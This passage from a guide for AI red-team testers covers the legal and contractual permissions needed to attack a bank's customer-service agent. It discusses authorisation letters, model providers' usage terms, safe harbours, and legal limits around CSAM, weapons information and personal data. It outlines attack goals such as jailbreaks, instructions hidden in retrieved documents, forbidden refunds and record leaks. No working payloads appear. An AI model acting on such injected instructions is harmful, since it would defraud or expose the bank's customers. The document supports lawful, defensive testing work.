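Asking the county was also compatible with the client's wish for secrecy. One senior county official could have signed the letter without telling the deputies, much as a control team keeps a covert test of a bank secret. McAndrew told KrebsOnSecurity that Coalfire would probably insist on informing law enforcement before future tests of public bodies.

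Testing the bank's agent could cause the same kind of dispute. If a supplier owns the refund system, the bank is in much the same position as the courts, which used a building the county owned. Even with the bank's genuine permission to attack the agent, the supplier could call the police when false refunds appeared on its machines.

### Checking the person who signs

McAndrew admitted that if a client's chief security officer asked for a test of certain IP addresses, Coalfire would normally have accepted the request as sufficient authorisation. A tester can verify the client's authority more thoroughly with seven checks, most of which take a phone call or a short email.

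1. Identity. Call the signatory through the organisation's published main number, and don't rely on the number in their email. An impostor could otherwise hire a tester to attack someone else's system.
2. Office. Ask for the board resolution, signing policy or written delegation that lets this person permit an attack, not just pay for one. If the document is unclear, ask the client's lawyers to confirm its meaning in writing.
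3. Ownership of each asset. Go through the list of targets and ask for evidence that the client controls each one, such as the account number at the cloud host or the contract for the refund system. Ask who else uses it, who guards it and who would call the police. In Iowa, the last two questions would have led to the sheriff.
4. Affiliates. A bank's parent company, card business and overseas branches may be separate legal entities. Find out which one owns the account records and have that entity sign too, unless the signatory can show authority to act for it.
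5. Dates. Make sure that the permission covers every day and hour of the planned work, in a stated time zone. If the signatory leaves or the bank replaces a target during the test, ask for a new confirmation.
6. Jurisdictions. List where the testers will sit, where the machines are and which country's law governs each owner. Get local advice on any country whose law the tester doesn't know.
7. A contact who answers. Call each emergency contact before the test, at an hour when testing will take place. Ask them to describe what the letter permits. A contact who says "I think that's covered" needs a briefing before the test begins.

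If the client can't prove it owns an asset, the tester can exclude that asset and test the rest, provided the attacks won't reach the excluded asset indirectly. For example, taking a refund system off the target list isn't enough if a bank's AI agent can still issue live refunds through it. The bank would first have to disconnect the system or replace it with a dummy.

Some clients will offer to cover the tester's losses if the client's claim of authority proves wrong. Such an indemnity shifts the financial cost of a mistake to the client, but it doesn't make the access lawful or protect anyone from criminal liability.

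### What the authorisation letter must contain

The letter should be short enough for a police officer or a night-shift engineer to read on the spot. It must agree with the rules of engagement, and it needs to include:

- the testers' full names and employer
- the exact targets, including the version of the agent, with exclusions
- the permitted acts, in plain words, including any change to data
- the start and end of the permission, with the hours and time zone
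- the owner of each target, with that owner's consent attached if it isn't the client
- the signatory's name, office and source of authority
- at least two contacts, and an independent way to verify them
- how the client can withdraw permission

For the bank, the key sentences might read as follows. The schedules hold the names and technical details.

> The bank authorises the testers named in Schedule 1 to attack version 4.2 of its customer-service agent and the connected systems in Schedule 2 at any hour between 9 a.m. on 3 May 2027 and 5 p.m. on 28 May 2027, New York time. The testers may send the agent hostile messages, hide instructions in documents that it reads, and try to make it reveal records or pay refunds, using only the test accounts in Schedule 3. The bank consents to the access these acts involve and to the changes they make to data in those accounts. The testers may not deliberately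 target any other account. The bank owns the systems marked "bank" in Schedule 2 and is entitled to permit these acts on them. This letter does not permit attacks on any other system in that schedule until its owner has signed the attached consent. I sign as chief operating officer under the board's delegation of 12 January 2027, and the bank's general counsel has confirmed in writing that the delegation covers this test. Anyone can verify this letter by calling the main number on the bank's website and asking for either contact named below, at least one of whom will be available whenever testing is under way. The bank may withdraw this permission at any time by phoning the test leader, who will stop the test at once.

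The sentence about changes to data is there because US and UK law both treat damage separately from access. The third paragraph keeps the bank from claiming more authority than it has, which was the weakness in the Iowa letter. It also gives the tester a simple rule for the first morning, that nobody touches the refund system unless the refund supplier has signed.

The bank may object most to getting its general counsel's confirmation, since lawyers dislike vouching for technical work. The tester can offer to limit the confirmation to whether this officer may permit these acts on the bank's own systems. If the general counsel still won't confirm that, the tester shouldn't start.

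## Permission from model providers, cloud hosts and owners of connected systems

The bank's authorisation letter covers only the bank's own systems. Outside companies supply the rest, such as the model and the cloud hosting, and the bank can't release a tester from their terms of use.

### Why the client's consent doesn't waive the provider's terms

Under the 1 May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, its contract for business customers, the customer promises not to bypass OpenAI's safety mitigations and not to permit its end users to do so. "End users" include consultants whom the customer authorises to use its account and anyone who uses the customer's applications. A tester working for the bank fits both descriptions. If the bank authorises a jailbreak test without OpenAI's agreement, its authorisation letter is written evidence that it broke its promise.

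The bank would bear most of the cost. It must cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims over use that violates the agreement, and the agreement's liability cap doesn't limit that duty. Breaking the restrictions also exposes the bank to claims for indirect losses, which the agreement otherwise excludes. A lawsuit over a careful test seems unlikely, but account suspension is a realistic risk.

The tester should also ask which version of the terms applies. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page that tracks the agreement, dates the current version 1 January 2026. Under the May 2025 version, a customer generally follows the usage policies in force when it last signed an order form or renewed, so two banks testing on the same day could have different rules. A signed order form also takes precedence over the usage policies, so it is a good place to record permission for a test.

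### Attempts to get past safeguards

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, separately forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". The ban on circumvention applies even to solicited tests, so it wouldn't help a client much to argue that its own request makes a test solicited. OpenAI doesn't define "unsolicited", and could also answer that it never requested the test.

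OpenAI can grant exceptions to specific partners case by case. It may require written terms, and each exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. An exception for the bank should therefore name the tester.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people using other companies' products built on its Claude models. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* gives the policy's effective date as 12 November 2026. Without Anthropic's prior authorisation, users may not intentionally bypass guardrails, and the policy's examples include jailbreaking and prompt injection (slipping instructions into what a model reads).

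Elsewhere in the same policy, Anthropic allows security testing that the system's owner has authorised. This permission applies only to the rules on compromising computers and networks. It doesn't change the rule on guardrails, though a client could easily think it does.

It also matters whose safeguards an attack defeats. A tester who hides an instruction that makes the agent pay a forbidden refund defeats a restriction the bank wrote, while one who gets the model to write malware defeats a restriction the provider built. One can fairly argue that providers' terms don't cover the refund attack, since OpenAI refers to "our safeguards" and Anthropic to guardrails within its own products. The argument is weaker for Anthropic, which explicitly names prompt injection. But a single message may test both the bank's and the provider's defences, and the provider's monitoring may not distinguish a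 hired tester from a real attacker, so asking for permission is safer than relying on the distinction between the bank's safeguards and the provider's.

### Other ways to break a licence

A tester can breach the terms without attempting a jailbreak. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement prohibits customers from sharing one person's login with others or transferring API keys (the codes that let software use the model) to a third party, so the bank should not email its key to the tester. It can instead create a user account for each tester or have them attack through the chat window that customers will use.

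The number of attempts can also conflict with rate limits, which the agreement prohibits getting around. The bank's acceptance criteria call for 12 attacks run 300 times each, or 3,600 runs. The bank can ask for a higher limit or spread the runs over more days. The agreement also prohibits attempts to copy a model through its answers, which it treats as reverse engineering, so testing that risk requires the provider's specific consent.

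Testers may want to reuse the results to train their own tools. OpenAI's 2025 agreement lets customers use outputs to build classifiers, which sort data into categories, as long as they don't distribute or sell the classifiers. OpenAI's 2026 usage policies forbid using outputs to train substitutes for its models, except where the customer's agreement allows it. Anthropic requires prior authorisation for training any AI model on its outputs. A tester who wants to build a better attack detector from the bank's transcripts should first ask both the provider and the bank.

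Switching off safety features for a test can also reduce the client's legal protection. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, the company covers API customers against claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, unless the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

### What a cloud host's permission covers

According to an undated support page, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers run penetration tests against or from resources in their own accounts without approval. They may not test AWS infrastructure outside those accounts or AWS services themselves. Anyone who finds a security flaw in an AWS service during a test must contact AWS immediately.

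AWS requires a separate request form for red-team exercises, simulated phishing and malware tests. It doesn't explain on that page how a red-team exercise differs from a penetration test, so a tester hired for an "AI red team" should ask AWS rather than just call the job a penetration test. For network stress tests above its limits, AWS asks for the request at least 14 business days ahead, so a test starting on 3 May 2027 would need a request by 13 April.

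For a hosted model, the permission a tester needs depends on how the client gets the model. If the client runs an open model on machines in its AWS account, AWS's general permission covers tests of those machines, but the client must also check the model's licence. If the client uses Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from many companies, the tester may attack the client's application and storage but not Bedrock itself.

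Permission from AWS also doesn't replace permission from the company that makes the model. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic sells its own models on Bedrock, and customers agree to the version of its terms dated 18 August 2025. Those terms include the Usage Policy. AWS sells Alibaba's Qwen models on Bedrock, subject to each model's licence. The tester therefore needs to know the seller as well as the model.

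Anthropic's policy likewise applies to customers who use Claude through Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. Google and Microsoft set their own rules for tests on their clouds, which may differ from those of AWS. If the agent runs on one of Google's own models, the bank also needs Google's permission to test the model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists Google among the companies whose terms prohibited jailbreaks and similar attacks.

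| Terms and date | Allowed | Needs approval | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI usage policies, 20 November 2026 | Model evaluation and benchmarking | Exceptions for specific partners | Unsolicited safety testing; circumventing safeguards |
| OpenAI Services Agreement, 1 May 2025 version | Use by consultants whom the customer authorises | Departures from the standard terms, for example in a signed order form | Bypassing safety mitigations or rate limits; transferring API keys |
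| Anthropic Usage Policy, 12 November 2026 | Security testing of a system with its owner's authorisation | Jailbreaking and prompt injection; training on outputs | Using another account to get around a ban |
| AWS testing rules, undated | Penetration tests of the customer's own resources | Red-team exercises, simulated phishing, malware tests, large stress tests | Tests of AWS services themselves |

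### Account suspension

A provider can act on a suspected breach much faster than a court. Under the terms for Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic may suspend some or all of a customer's access if it reasonably believes that the customer or any user is breaking its usage rules. Anthropic must make reasonable efforts to give written notice, but it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's direct commercial terms, dated 17 June 2025, exclude liability in the same way.

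OpenAI's May 2025 agreement is somewhat less strict. If one end user breaks the rules, OpenAI may first ask the customer to suspend that person's account. OpenAI can still suspend the whole service for a violation, without warning if necessary, but will help restore access once the customer has fixed the problem. Its 2026 policies let users appeal enforcement decisions.

The bank's agent hasn't launched, but the bank's staff may use other tools on the same account. Running the test from a separate account could limit disruption to those tools. The bank still needs the provider's permission and should explain what the new account is for. Anthropic prohibits using multiple accounts to avoid detection, and an unexplained new account that sends only hostile messages could look like an attempt to do that.

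There is little evidence on how often providers suspend testers. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending people doing public-interest research, Midjourney most often. One artist who was investigating whether Midjourney copied protected images lost access repeatedly, without warning or explanation. The researchers also called OpenAI's enforcement "often lax", and they withheld most details to protect people's anonymity. These cases show that providers can suspend people acting in good faith, but they don't establish a rate, and they involve independent researchers rather than paid testers whose client had asked for permission.

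### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish good-faith testing within stated limits. Two versions are relevant here, and each protects a tester only once the company that owns the system adopts it.

#### The 2024 proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to commit voluntarily to a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue researchers who followed its disclosure rules. It would treat their work as authorised under US computer-crime law, waive conflicting terms of use for that research, and, if someone else sued them, make it known that they had acted in good faith. Under the technical safe harbour, the developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise these researchers' accounts, let them appeal, and reinstate anyone it had wrongly suspended.

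In return, researchers would have to test only systems in scope, report flaws promptly, avoid other people's data, and usually keep the details confidential for about 90 days.

The proposal followed a review of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. The reviewers found an appeals process at only three, OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Existing safe harbours mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to accounts, and left out jailbreaks and harmful output. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which makes a promise of protection much less useful.

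Two companies were partial exceptions. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. Cohere allowed deliberate stress tests and adversarial attacks but made no explicit legal promise, according to a post by some of the same researchers for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Companies have since rewritten their policies, so a tester should read the current terms rather than rely on the review.

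The proposal doesn't fit paid work well. It is meant for public-interest research, and a confidential test for a bank mainly serves the bank, although protection would depend on how researchers behave rather than who they are. The duty to report flaws promptly to the developer could also conflict with the tester's non-disclosure agreement. Even if every developer fully adopted the proposal, it wouldn't protect anyone from prosecution, because a developer can only promise not to bring its own claims.

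#### HackerOne's safe harbour

HackerOne, which runs programmes for outsiders to report security flaws, launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reports that an organisation adopting it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms, and support researchers if third parties bring claims over the authorised work.

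Each HackerOne customer has to switch on the AI safe harbour, whereas the older safe harbour for conventional security research is on by default in new programmes. The AI safe harbour doesn't add any system to a programme's scope, but it improves on the policies that Longpre and colleagues criticised, because HackerOne holds that an organisation shouldn't decide alone what counts as good faith and can't withdraw protection retroactively.

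Payment doesn't seem to rule out protection, since HackerOne recommends safe harbours for bug bounties, which pay people for the flaws they find. But that recommendation doesn't address testing under a negotiated contract. The protection covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If the bank adopted it, this would add little to a good authorisation letter. A model provider's adoption would help the tester more, if the provider's programme included the model and the kind of attack planned.

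### The tester's own attack tools

The AI models that testers use to write attacks or judge answers come with terms too, and the client's permission doesn't affect them.

A tester might use Claude to write hidden instructions for the bank's agent. Anthropic allows security work that a system's owner has authorised, but its automatic safeguards may still block some of it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as updated on 6 October, relaxes those safeguards for approved organisations. Its Red Team Access tier covers authorised penetration testing and red teaming, for up to 75 people.

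The testing firm must apply in its own name, and an accreditation such as CREST's can serve as evidence. The first approval covers only work on the firm's own systems. Work for clients needs a second approval, usually as a "managed service". Anthropic aims to decide on the first application in two weeks, though these reviews were taking longer in October. It aims to decide on the second in about one week. A firm that applies only after signing a contract could easily miss the start date.

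The managed-service rules may also conflict with the bank's request for logs that let it replay every serious finding. The rules let the client receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, not the model's raw output, and the logs will contain Claude's output if Claude wrote the attacks. The tester should ask Anthropic before signing whether reviewed attack prompts count as finished work. If they don't, the tester can write those attacks by hand or with a different model.

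Approval to use Claude as an attack tool doesn't authorise an attack on Claude itself. Anthropic's Usage Policy still applies in full to members of the programme, so a firm that uses Claude to attack the bank's Claude-based agent needs permission both to use Claude as the tool and to attack it. The policy also forbids using Claude to get around the guardrails or terms of other platforms. If the bank's agent ran on an OpenAI model and OpenAI had refused the test, a tester who attacked it with Claude anyway could lose access to both companies' models.

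OpenAI prohibits using its models to breach someone else's system and states no exception for tests the system's owner has authorised. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reports that the company planned a trusted-partner system for known groups. A tester should have written approval from OpenAI before building a service around its models.

The tester can avoid the risk of suspension by running an open model on its own machines. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers liked Meta's Llama models partly for this reason. The tester still has to follow the model's licence. The Llama 2 licence, for example, ended a user's rights if they used the model's output in intellectual-property litigation.

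### The bank's table of permissions

Suppose the bank's agent uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock. It searches a retrieval store of help pages and account records in the bank's own AWS account. It pays refunds through an outside supplier and sends receipts through an email company. The tester can list the owner of each system and what to do if that owner refuses permission.

| Part | Owner | Source of permission | Techniques covered | Fallback if refused |
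|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Anthropic | Written authorisation under its Usage Policy | Jailbreaks and prompt injection, from a named account | A script that plays the part of a deceived model |
| Cloud | AWS | General permission for the bank's own resources, plus an approved request for a red-team exercise | Attacks on the bank's application and storage, but not on Bedrock | Penetration tests of the bank's resources only |
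| Retrieval store | The bank | The authorisation letter | Hidden instructions in test documents; attempts to read other test accounts | A copy containing invented records |
| Payment tool | The refund supplier | Signed consent attached to the letter | False refunds to test accounts, up to an agreed total | A dummy that logs requests and pays nothing |
| Email service | The email company | Its terms, or written consent if they prohibit the test | Messages with hidden instructions, sent only to test addresses | A mail trap that captures messages without delivering them |

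The fallbacks for the last three parts lose little information, because the tester can still see what the agent tried to do. Losing the model is more serious. A script can send the refund system the requests that a deceived model might send, which would show whether the bank's limits stop a forbidden payment, but not how often an attacker could deceive the model. If Anthropic refused permission, the bank would have to rewrite the 300-run requirement in its purpose statement before work started. Testing with an open model instead would measure the success rate of attacks on a different agent.

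The payment row may not list every owner. OpenAI warns users of its agents that third-party terms may apply to payments the agents make, and such terms may also apply to payments made by the bank's agent. The tester should ask the refund supplier whether a card network or another bank handles the money, and whether test payments can be stopped before they reach it.

The bank should make the request to Anthropic, because it holds the account, and give the tester a copy of the answer. It might write:

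> We ask Anthropic to authorise the firm named below to test our customer-service agent, which runs on Claude through Amazon Bedrock, from 3 to 28 May 2027. The firm will use jailbreak prompts and hidden instructions to try to make the agent reveal test records or pay forbidden refunds. It will run up to 6,000 conversations from the separate account listed below. It will not seek instructions for weapons or train any model on the outputs, and it will tell you about any flaw it finds in Claude itself. Please confirm in writing that your Usage Policy permits this test and that you will not suspend our other accounts or the firm's because of it. Please also name someone we can call if your systems block the test account.

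The limit of 6,000 conversations covers the 3,600 planned runs and leaves 2,400 for attacks the tester chooses. The promise to report flaws in Claude gives Anthropic a reason to agree, but the bank must first make sure that its non-disclosure agreement allows the tester to report them.

Anthropic may not reply in time. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that applications to developers' access programmes sometimes went unanswered. The client may then offer a contractual promise that it has every consent it needs, but this won't reopen a suspended account. The bank and the tester can instead set a deadline, such as 16 April, after which they treat silence as a refusal and start planning the test with the script.

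## Tests that produce illegal or dangerous material or expose personal data

A test can be unlawful even if every owner has agreed to it, because a successful attack may produce material that the law restricts. This could be an image that nobody is allowed to possess, technical instructions that the tester can't legally show to a foreign colleague, or the account history of a customer who knows nothing about the test. The bank, Anthropic and the refund supplier can't waive these laws.

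### Child sexual abuse material

A company that sells an image generator has good reason to ask whether users can make it produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found 3,512 such AI-generated images on a single dark-web forum in one month. A tester who checks for this in the obvious way, by asking the generator for such an image, will have produced CSAM if the attack works.

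#### US law

US federal law makes it a crime to produce, distribute, receive or knowingly possess child pornography. The definition includes computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from those of a real minor, and images altered to show an identifiable child. A separate offence covers obscene images of child abuse, including drawings, even if the child doesn't exist. Receiving or distributing child pornography carries at least five years in prison.

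These laws have no exception for AI testers. The closest is a defence to possession for someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them. That might protect a tester who came across an image by accident, but not one who made images on purpose. An automated test with 300 runs could also exceed the limit before anyone looked at the results. The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research doesn't help either, since it covers only charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

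The constitutional position is less settled. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images, because the Supreme Court has protected the private possession of obscene material at home since 1969. He let the charges of producing and distributing the images proceed, and prosecutors appealed the dismissal. Even if higher courts agreed with him, this protection would be very unlikely to cover a firm that makes images for a fee on rented servers, because it applies to private possession at home.

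#### UK law

Britain is stricter about synthetic child abuse images. Gullon-Scott (2026) argues in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that British law would not allow the result a US court reached. A government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), confirms that creating, possessing or distributing child abuse images is illegal even if AI generated them. Making one carries up to ten years in prison.

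AISI slightly overstates the law when it describes creating or possessing CSAM as illegal "in all contexts". UK law already has defences for people who need to make an image to prevent or investigate crime, or who have a legitimate reason to possess one, but defendants have to prove them. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), a case about a university lecturer, the High Court said that courts could be sceptical of claims of research, and should consider whether a genuine researcher had any alternative. A commercial tester usually has one. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) more accurately describes companies as "legally blocked" or facing "significant legal risk". The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) adds that testers may commit an offence by creating such images inadvertently.

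Testers can also commit offences without trying to make an image of a child. On 6 February 2026, *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought into force a ban on creating fake intimate images of adults without their consent. The ban also covers requesting such an image, so a tester may commit an offence by sending the prompt, even if the model refuses. Ministry of Justice guidance, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), outlines other new pornography offences in England and Wales, and anyone testing an image model there should check the guidance before writing prompts.

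The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool for generating child abuse images. The offence had not come into force by August 2026. In its factsheet, the government promises that the offence will not criminalise AI developers and says it targets offenders who optimise models for abuse. However, the Act's Scottish provisions cover any program, service or electronic information made or adapted to help create these images. That wording could cover a tester who fine-tunes an open model to see whether its safeguards can be removed, or who saves a set of prompts that defeat them.

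Under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, an organisation commits any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority. If a testing firm's head of operations orders an illegal test, the firm can be prosecuted as well as the manager.

#### The UK scheme for authorised testing

In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let approved organisations test models directly. The Bill has since become law, and ministers can now make regulations that give authorised testers a defence when they investigate whether someone built a technology to create prohibited material, or test whether it can be used to do so. The offences include those involving child abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images of adults.

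The power to make these regulations took effect on 29 June 2026, but it doesn't protect any tester by itself. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, and a minister must then authorise the particular tester. The Act sets no deadline for either step. A firm shouldn't attempt a direct test until the regulations are in force and it has an authorisation in its own name.

Authorisation may come with conditions and fees, and ministers may be able to suspend or withdraw it. The Home Office could also make it a crime, punishable by a fine, to break the conditions. AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations. It is working with the Home Office on safeguards to keep material from leaking, limit what testers do and protect their wellbeing.

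A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as likely testers. The Act doesn't exclude commercial red-team firms, but a firm shouldn't sell a test on the assumption that it will be authorised. A UK authorisation wouldn't be a defence under US law, so an authorised tester would have to keep the images off US servers.

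#### Substitute tests

Most testers will therefore need a method that can't produce an illegal image. One option is to disconnect the generator and test the filters on their own. The tester sends requests to the prompt filter and records only whether it blocks each one. A child-protection organisation can supply or review the requests. The tester can check the output filter with lawful pictures, for example by measuring how often it misclassifies clothed teenagers as adults.

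Testers can also test for lawful abilities that would make abuse possible. If a model can produce sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children, its developer should assume that someone may combine the two. The developer can then remove one ability or strengthen the safeguards without asking for proof. Testers can also examine what the developer did to keep abuse images out of the training data, and whether the company that hosts the model can detect and remove misused versions.

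AISI calls the methods that companies have used so far "indirect and imperfect". A filter may block every test request and still miss the wording that an offender finds. AISI and Thorn, a child-safety organisation, wrote a protocol for developers and hosts, which Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates to December 2025. In it, they also describe reliable detection of CSAM in outputs as an unsolved problem. The report should therefore give the share of requests that the filter blocked, without concluding that the model can't produce CSAM.

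A test designed for another purpose can still produce an illegal image. The tester should stop all runs and leave the image alone, without copying it, taking a screenshot or sending it to a colleague for a second opinion. A lawyer the firm chose before the test should then advise on reporting and deletion. The report to the client should describe what happened but not include the image.

### Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber material

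Instructions for a weapon are usually text, and much of the underlying science is public. Testers cannot know what a model will produce until it has produced it. An answer may be harmless nonsense, a textbook summary or something that would help an attacker, and the tester may lack the expertise to tell which.

#### Export controls and staff nationality

US export rules cover technical information as well as goods. Some cover military technical data and assistance to foreign nuclear programmes. Others, the Export Administration Regulations, restrict "technology" needed to develop, produce or use certain sensitive items, but generally exempt published information. It's harder to say whether that exemption applies when a model combines published fragments into an unpublished procedure.

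If a tester in New York shows controlled technology to a colleague who is a foreign national, US rules generally treat this as an export to the colleague's country, even though nothing has left the US. This may require a licence. Citizens, permanent residents and people with refugee status don't count as foreign under these rules. A blanket "US citizens only" policy therefore excludes more people than export controls require, and may violate US employment discrimination laws. UK and EU controls focus mainly on transfers abroad, so a London firm may have more trouble emailing a report to Boston than sharing it with its own staff.

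An export lawyer should review the subject matter before the tester assigns staff. Since nobody can classify an output in advance, the tester can treat any technical output as controlled until a specialist reviews it. This limits who may watch a live test and who may read the report, so the client's project manager may have to leave the screen-share.

The US restricts some exports of tools for delivering and controlling intrusion software, with exceptions for much legitimate security work, including vulnerability disclosure. So it is usually simpler to send a client a description of a flaw than a working attack tool. In the UK, possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist can be an offence unless the person has a reasonable excuse. A contract and a written test plan help to show a reasonable excuse, but showing one is harder for someone who keeps the information for years after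 the contract ends.

#### Storage and reporting

It's safer to avoid producing dangerous detail than to secure it afterwards. Testers can often score a refusal, or stop a conversation as soon as the model starts to comply. A biologist may need only an outline to judge whether the full answer would be useful. In cyberattack tests, malware can be replaced with a harmless marker file such as the EICAR test file, which antivirus companies have agreed their products should detect.

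If a test produces something dangerous, the tester can keep it in an encrypted store that only named staff can open, record who opens it, and delete it on a date set before the test began. The material shouldn't go into email, the client's ticket system or a grading model hosted on another company's servers. US export rules exempt some end-to-end encrypted transfers of unclassified technology, but the exemption has technical conditions and excludes storage in certain countries.

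Splitting the findings into two reports works better than putting everything in one. The client's report can give the subject area, the success rate and the recommended fix. A restricted annex can hold the prompts and outputs for the few people who need them to make the fix, who often work for the model provider rather than the client. Outside evaluators' published redaction rules are a useful guide to what belongs in each report.

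Some of this work belongs with specialists from the start. In the US, information about nuclear weapon design can be classified from the moment it exists, even if no government employee wrote it. When Anthropic assessed nuclear risks from its models, it worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. A commercial firm can help such an agency design attacks on a model without seeing the model's answers.

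Few deployers need these tests. In its draft request to Anthropic, the bank promises that the tester won't seek instructions for weapons. The bank gives up little by keeping this promise, because the model's knowledge of chemistry doesn't affect whether the agent should pay refunds.

### Personal data

In EU and UK law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. US law uses different terms, but the EU and UK rules can apply to a US bank with customers in Europe. Suppose the bank in the example has a branch in Dublin. The bank is the controller of its customers' records, and the tester is its processor for the test.

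Besides signing the data-processing agreement, the tester needs the bank's authorisation before passing transcripts to another processor, such as a company whose AI model grades the answers. If the tester decides to reuse the transcripts to train its own attack detector, it becomes a controller for that purpose and needs its own legal basis. Some clients' contracts ban sensitive personal data from a project.

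The bank may not need each customer's consent, because it may have a legitimate interest in testing its security. But using real records must be necessary, which is hard to argue if invented records would work just as well.

Synthetic data is usually enough to test whether an agent exposes personal data. The tester can create two synthetic accounts, sign in to one and try to make the agent reveal data from the other, which can demonstrate the flaw without exposing anyone. Each invented record can also contain a unique made-up phrase, so a script can detect a leak without a person reading the transcript. Replacing the names in real records with codes offers weaker protection, because a customer may still be identifiable from their payments.

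Synthetic accounts don't prevent accidents if the agent can still reach the real ones, so the test script should stop whenever an answer contains an account number that isn't on the list of test accounts. Otherwise, a 300-run test could collect 300 customers' details overnight.

#### When the bank's agent reveals a real customer

At 10:20 a.m. on Tuesday 11 May 2027, a tester who is signed in to one test account asks the agent for the records of another test account. The agent returns the name, address and recent payments of a real customer of the Dublin branch.

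The authorisation letter forbids the testers from deliberately targeting any other account. The tester hasn't broken it, because the exposure was an accident. Sending the same message again to see whether it works twice would be much harder to defend. The tester should instead take these steps:

1. Stop the attack and every automated run that could reach the same records.
2. Write down the time, the session number and the kinds of data exposed, but not the data itself.
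3. Phone the bank's emergency contact at once. EU law requires a processor to tell the controller about a breach without undue delay, and the contract can set a limit of one hour.
4. Restrict access to the transcript and list every place that may hold a copy, including backups and any model that grades answers.
5. Reproduce the flaw with synthetic accounts, after the bank has cut the agent off from real records.
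6. Delete the tester's copies when the bank gives written instructions to do so, and confirm the deletion in writing.

The bank may need the transcript to find out who else was exposed, so it can keep the original under restricted access instead of deleting it immediately. The report uses the synthetic version. Keeping the original also meets the bank's requirement for logs that let it replay every serious finding.

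The bank, as controller, decides whether to notify anyone. If the tester calls at 10:35, the bank has until about 10:35 on Friday to tell the data-protection regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put the customer at risk. The agent hasn't launched, and one tester bound by confidentiality saw the record, so the bank might reasonably decide not to notify. It must still record the breach and its reasons for not notifying. The decision could change if the bank finds in its logs that employees trying out the agent had been seeing other people's accounts for weeks. In that case the bank may also have to tell the customers, and its lawyers must check the separate US rules.

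Under the bank's purpose statement, the launch now waits until a fix passes a retest, even though the tester was looking for a different record.

### Sorting the tests

Before the contract is final, the tester can sort the proposed attacks into categories, checking legality first. If the likely output would be illegal for this tester to make or hold, encrypted storage and careful staff don't make it legal.

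| Decision | When to choose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test normally | The output is lawful and any personal data is invented | Forbidden refunds to a test account |
| Test under added conditions | The output is lawful, but a leak or mistake could harm someone | Attacks on a store that also holds real account records |
| Use a substitute | A direct test is unlawful or too dangerous, and a safer one answers most of the client's question | A harmless marker file instead of malware |
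| Hand to an authorised body | Only a direct test will answer the question, and another organisation can lawfully run it | Tests involving nuclear weapons information |
| Exclude | No lawful and safe test exists, or the answer wouldn't change the client's decision | Weapons instructions from the bank's agent |

A direct CSAM test belongs in the fourth category only if an organisation with a valid authorisation agrees to run it. Otherwise the tester uses a substitute and includes the direct test in the report's list of tests not run.

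A test's category can change during the work. If a routine test of the bank's agent produces working malware, the tester stops, secures the output, and either does the remaining runs under added conditions or uses a substitute. The rules of engagement should name the person at the testing firm who makes that decision, and that person's bonus shouldn't depend on finishing by 28 May.

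## Access to the system and a safe place to test it

A tester with every permission may still be unable to answer the client's question if the client has provided only a chat window. The parties can avoid this by starting from the conclusion they hope to read in the report and working out what the tester would need to see or interact with to support it.

### What each kind of access can support

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. It is for people who test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, but these distinctions also suit ordinary commercial work.

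With query-only (black-box) access, the tester sends messages and reads the replies. An outside attacker has the same view, so the tester can report, for example, that a customer at the chat window could get a forbidden refund in two of 300 attempts. Query-only testing gives only weak evidence that the agent is safe, because testers can try only a tiny share of the possible messages and the results depend heavily on their technique.

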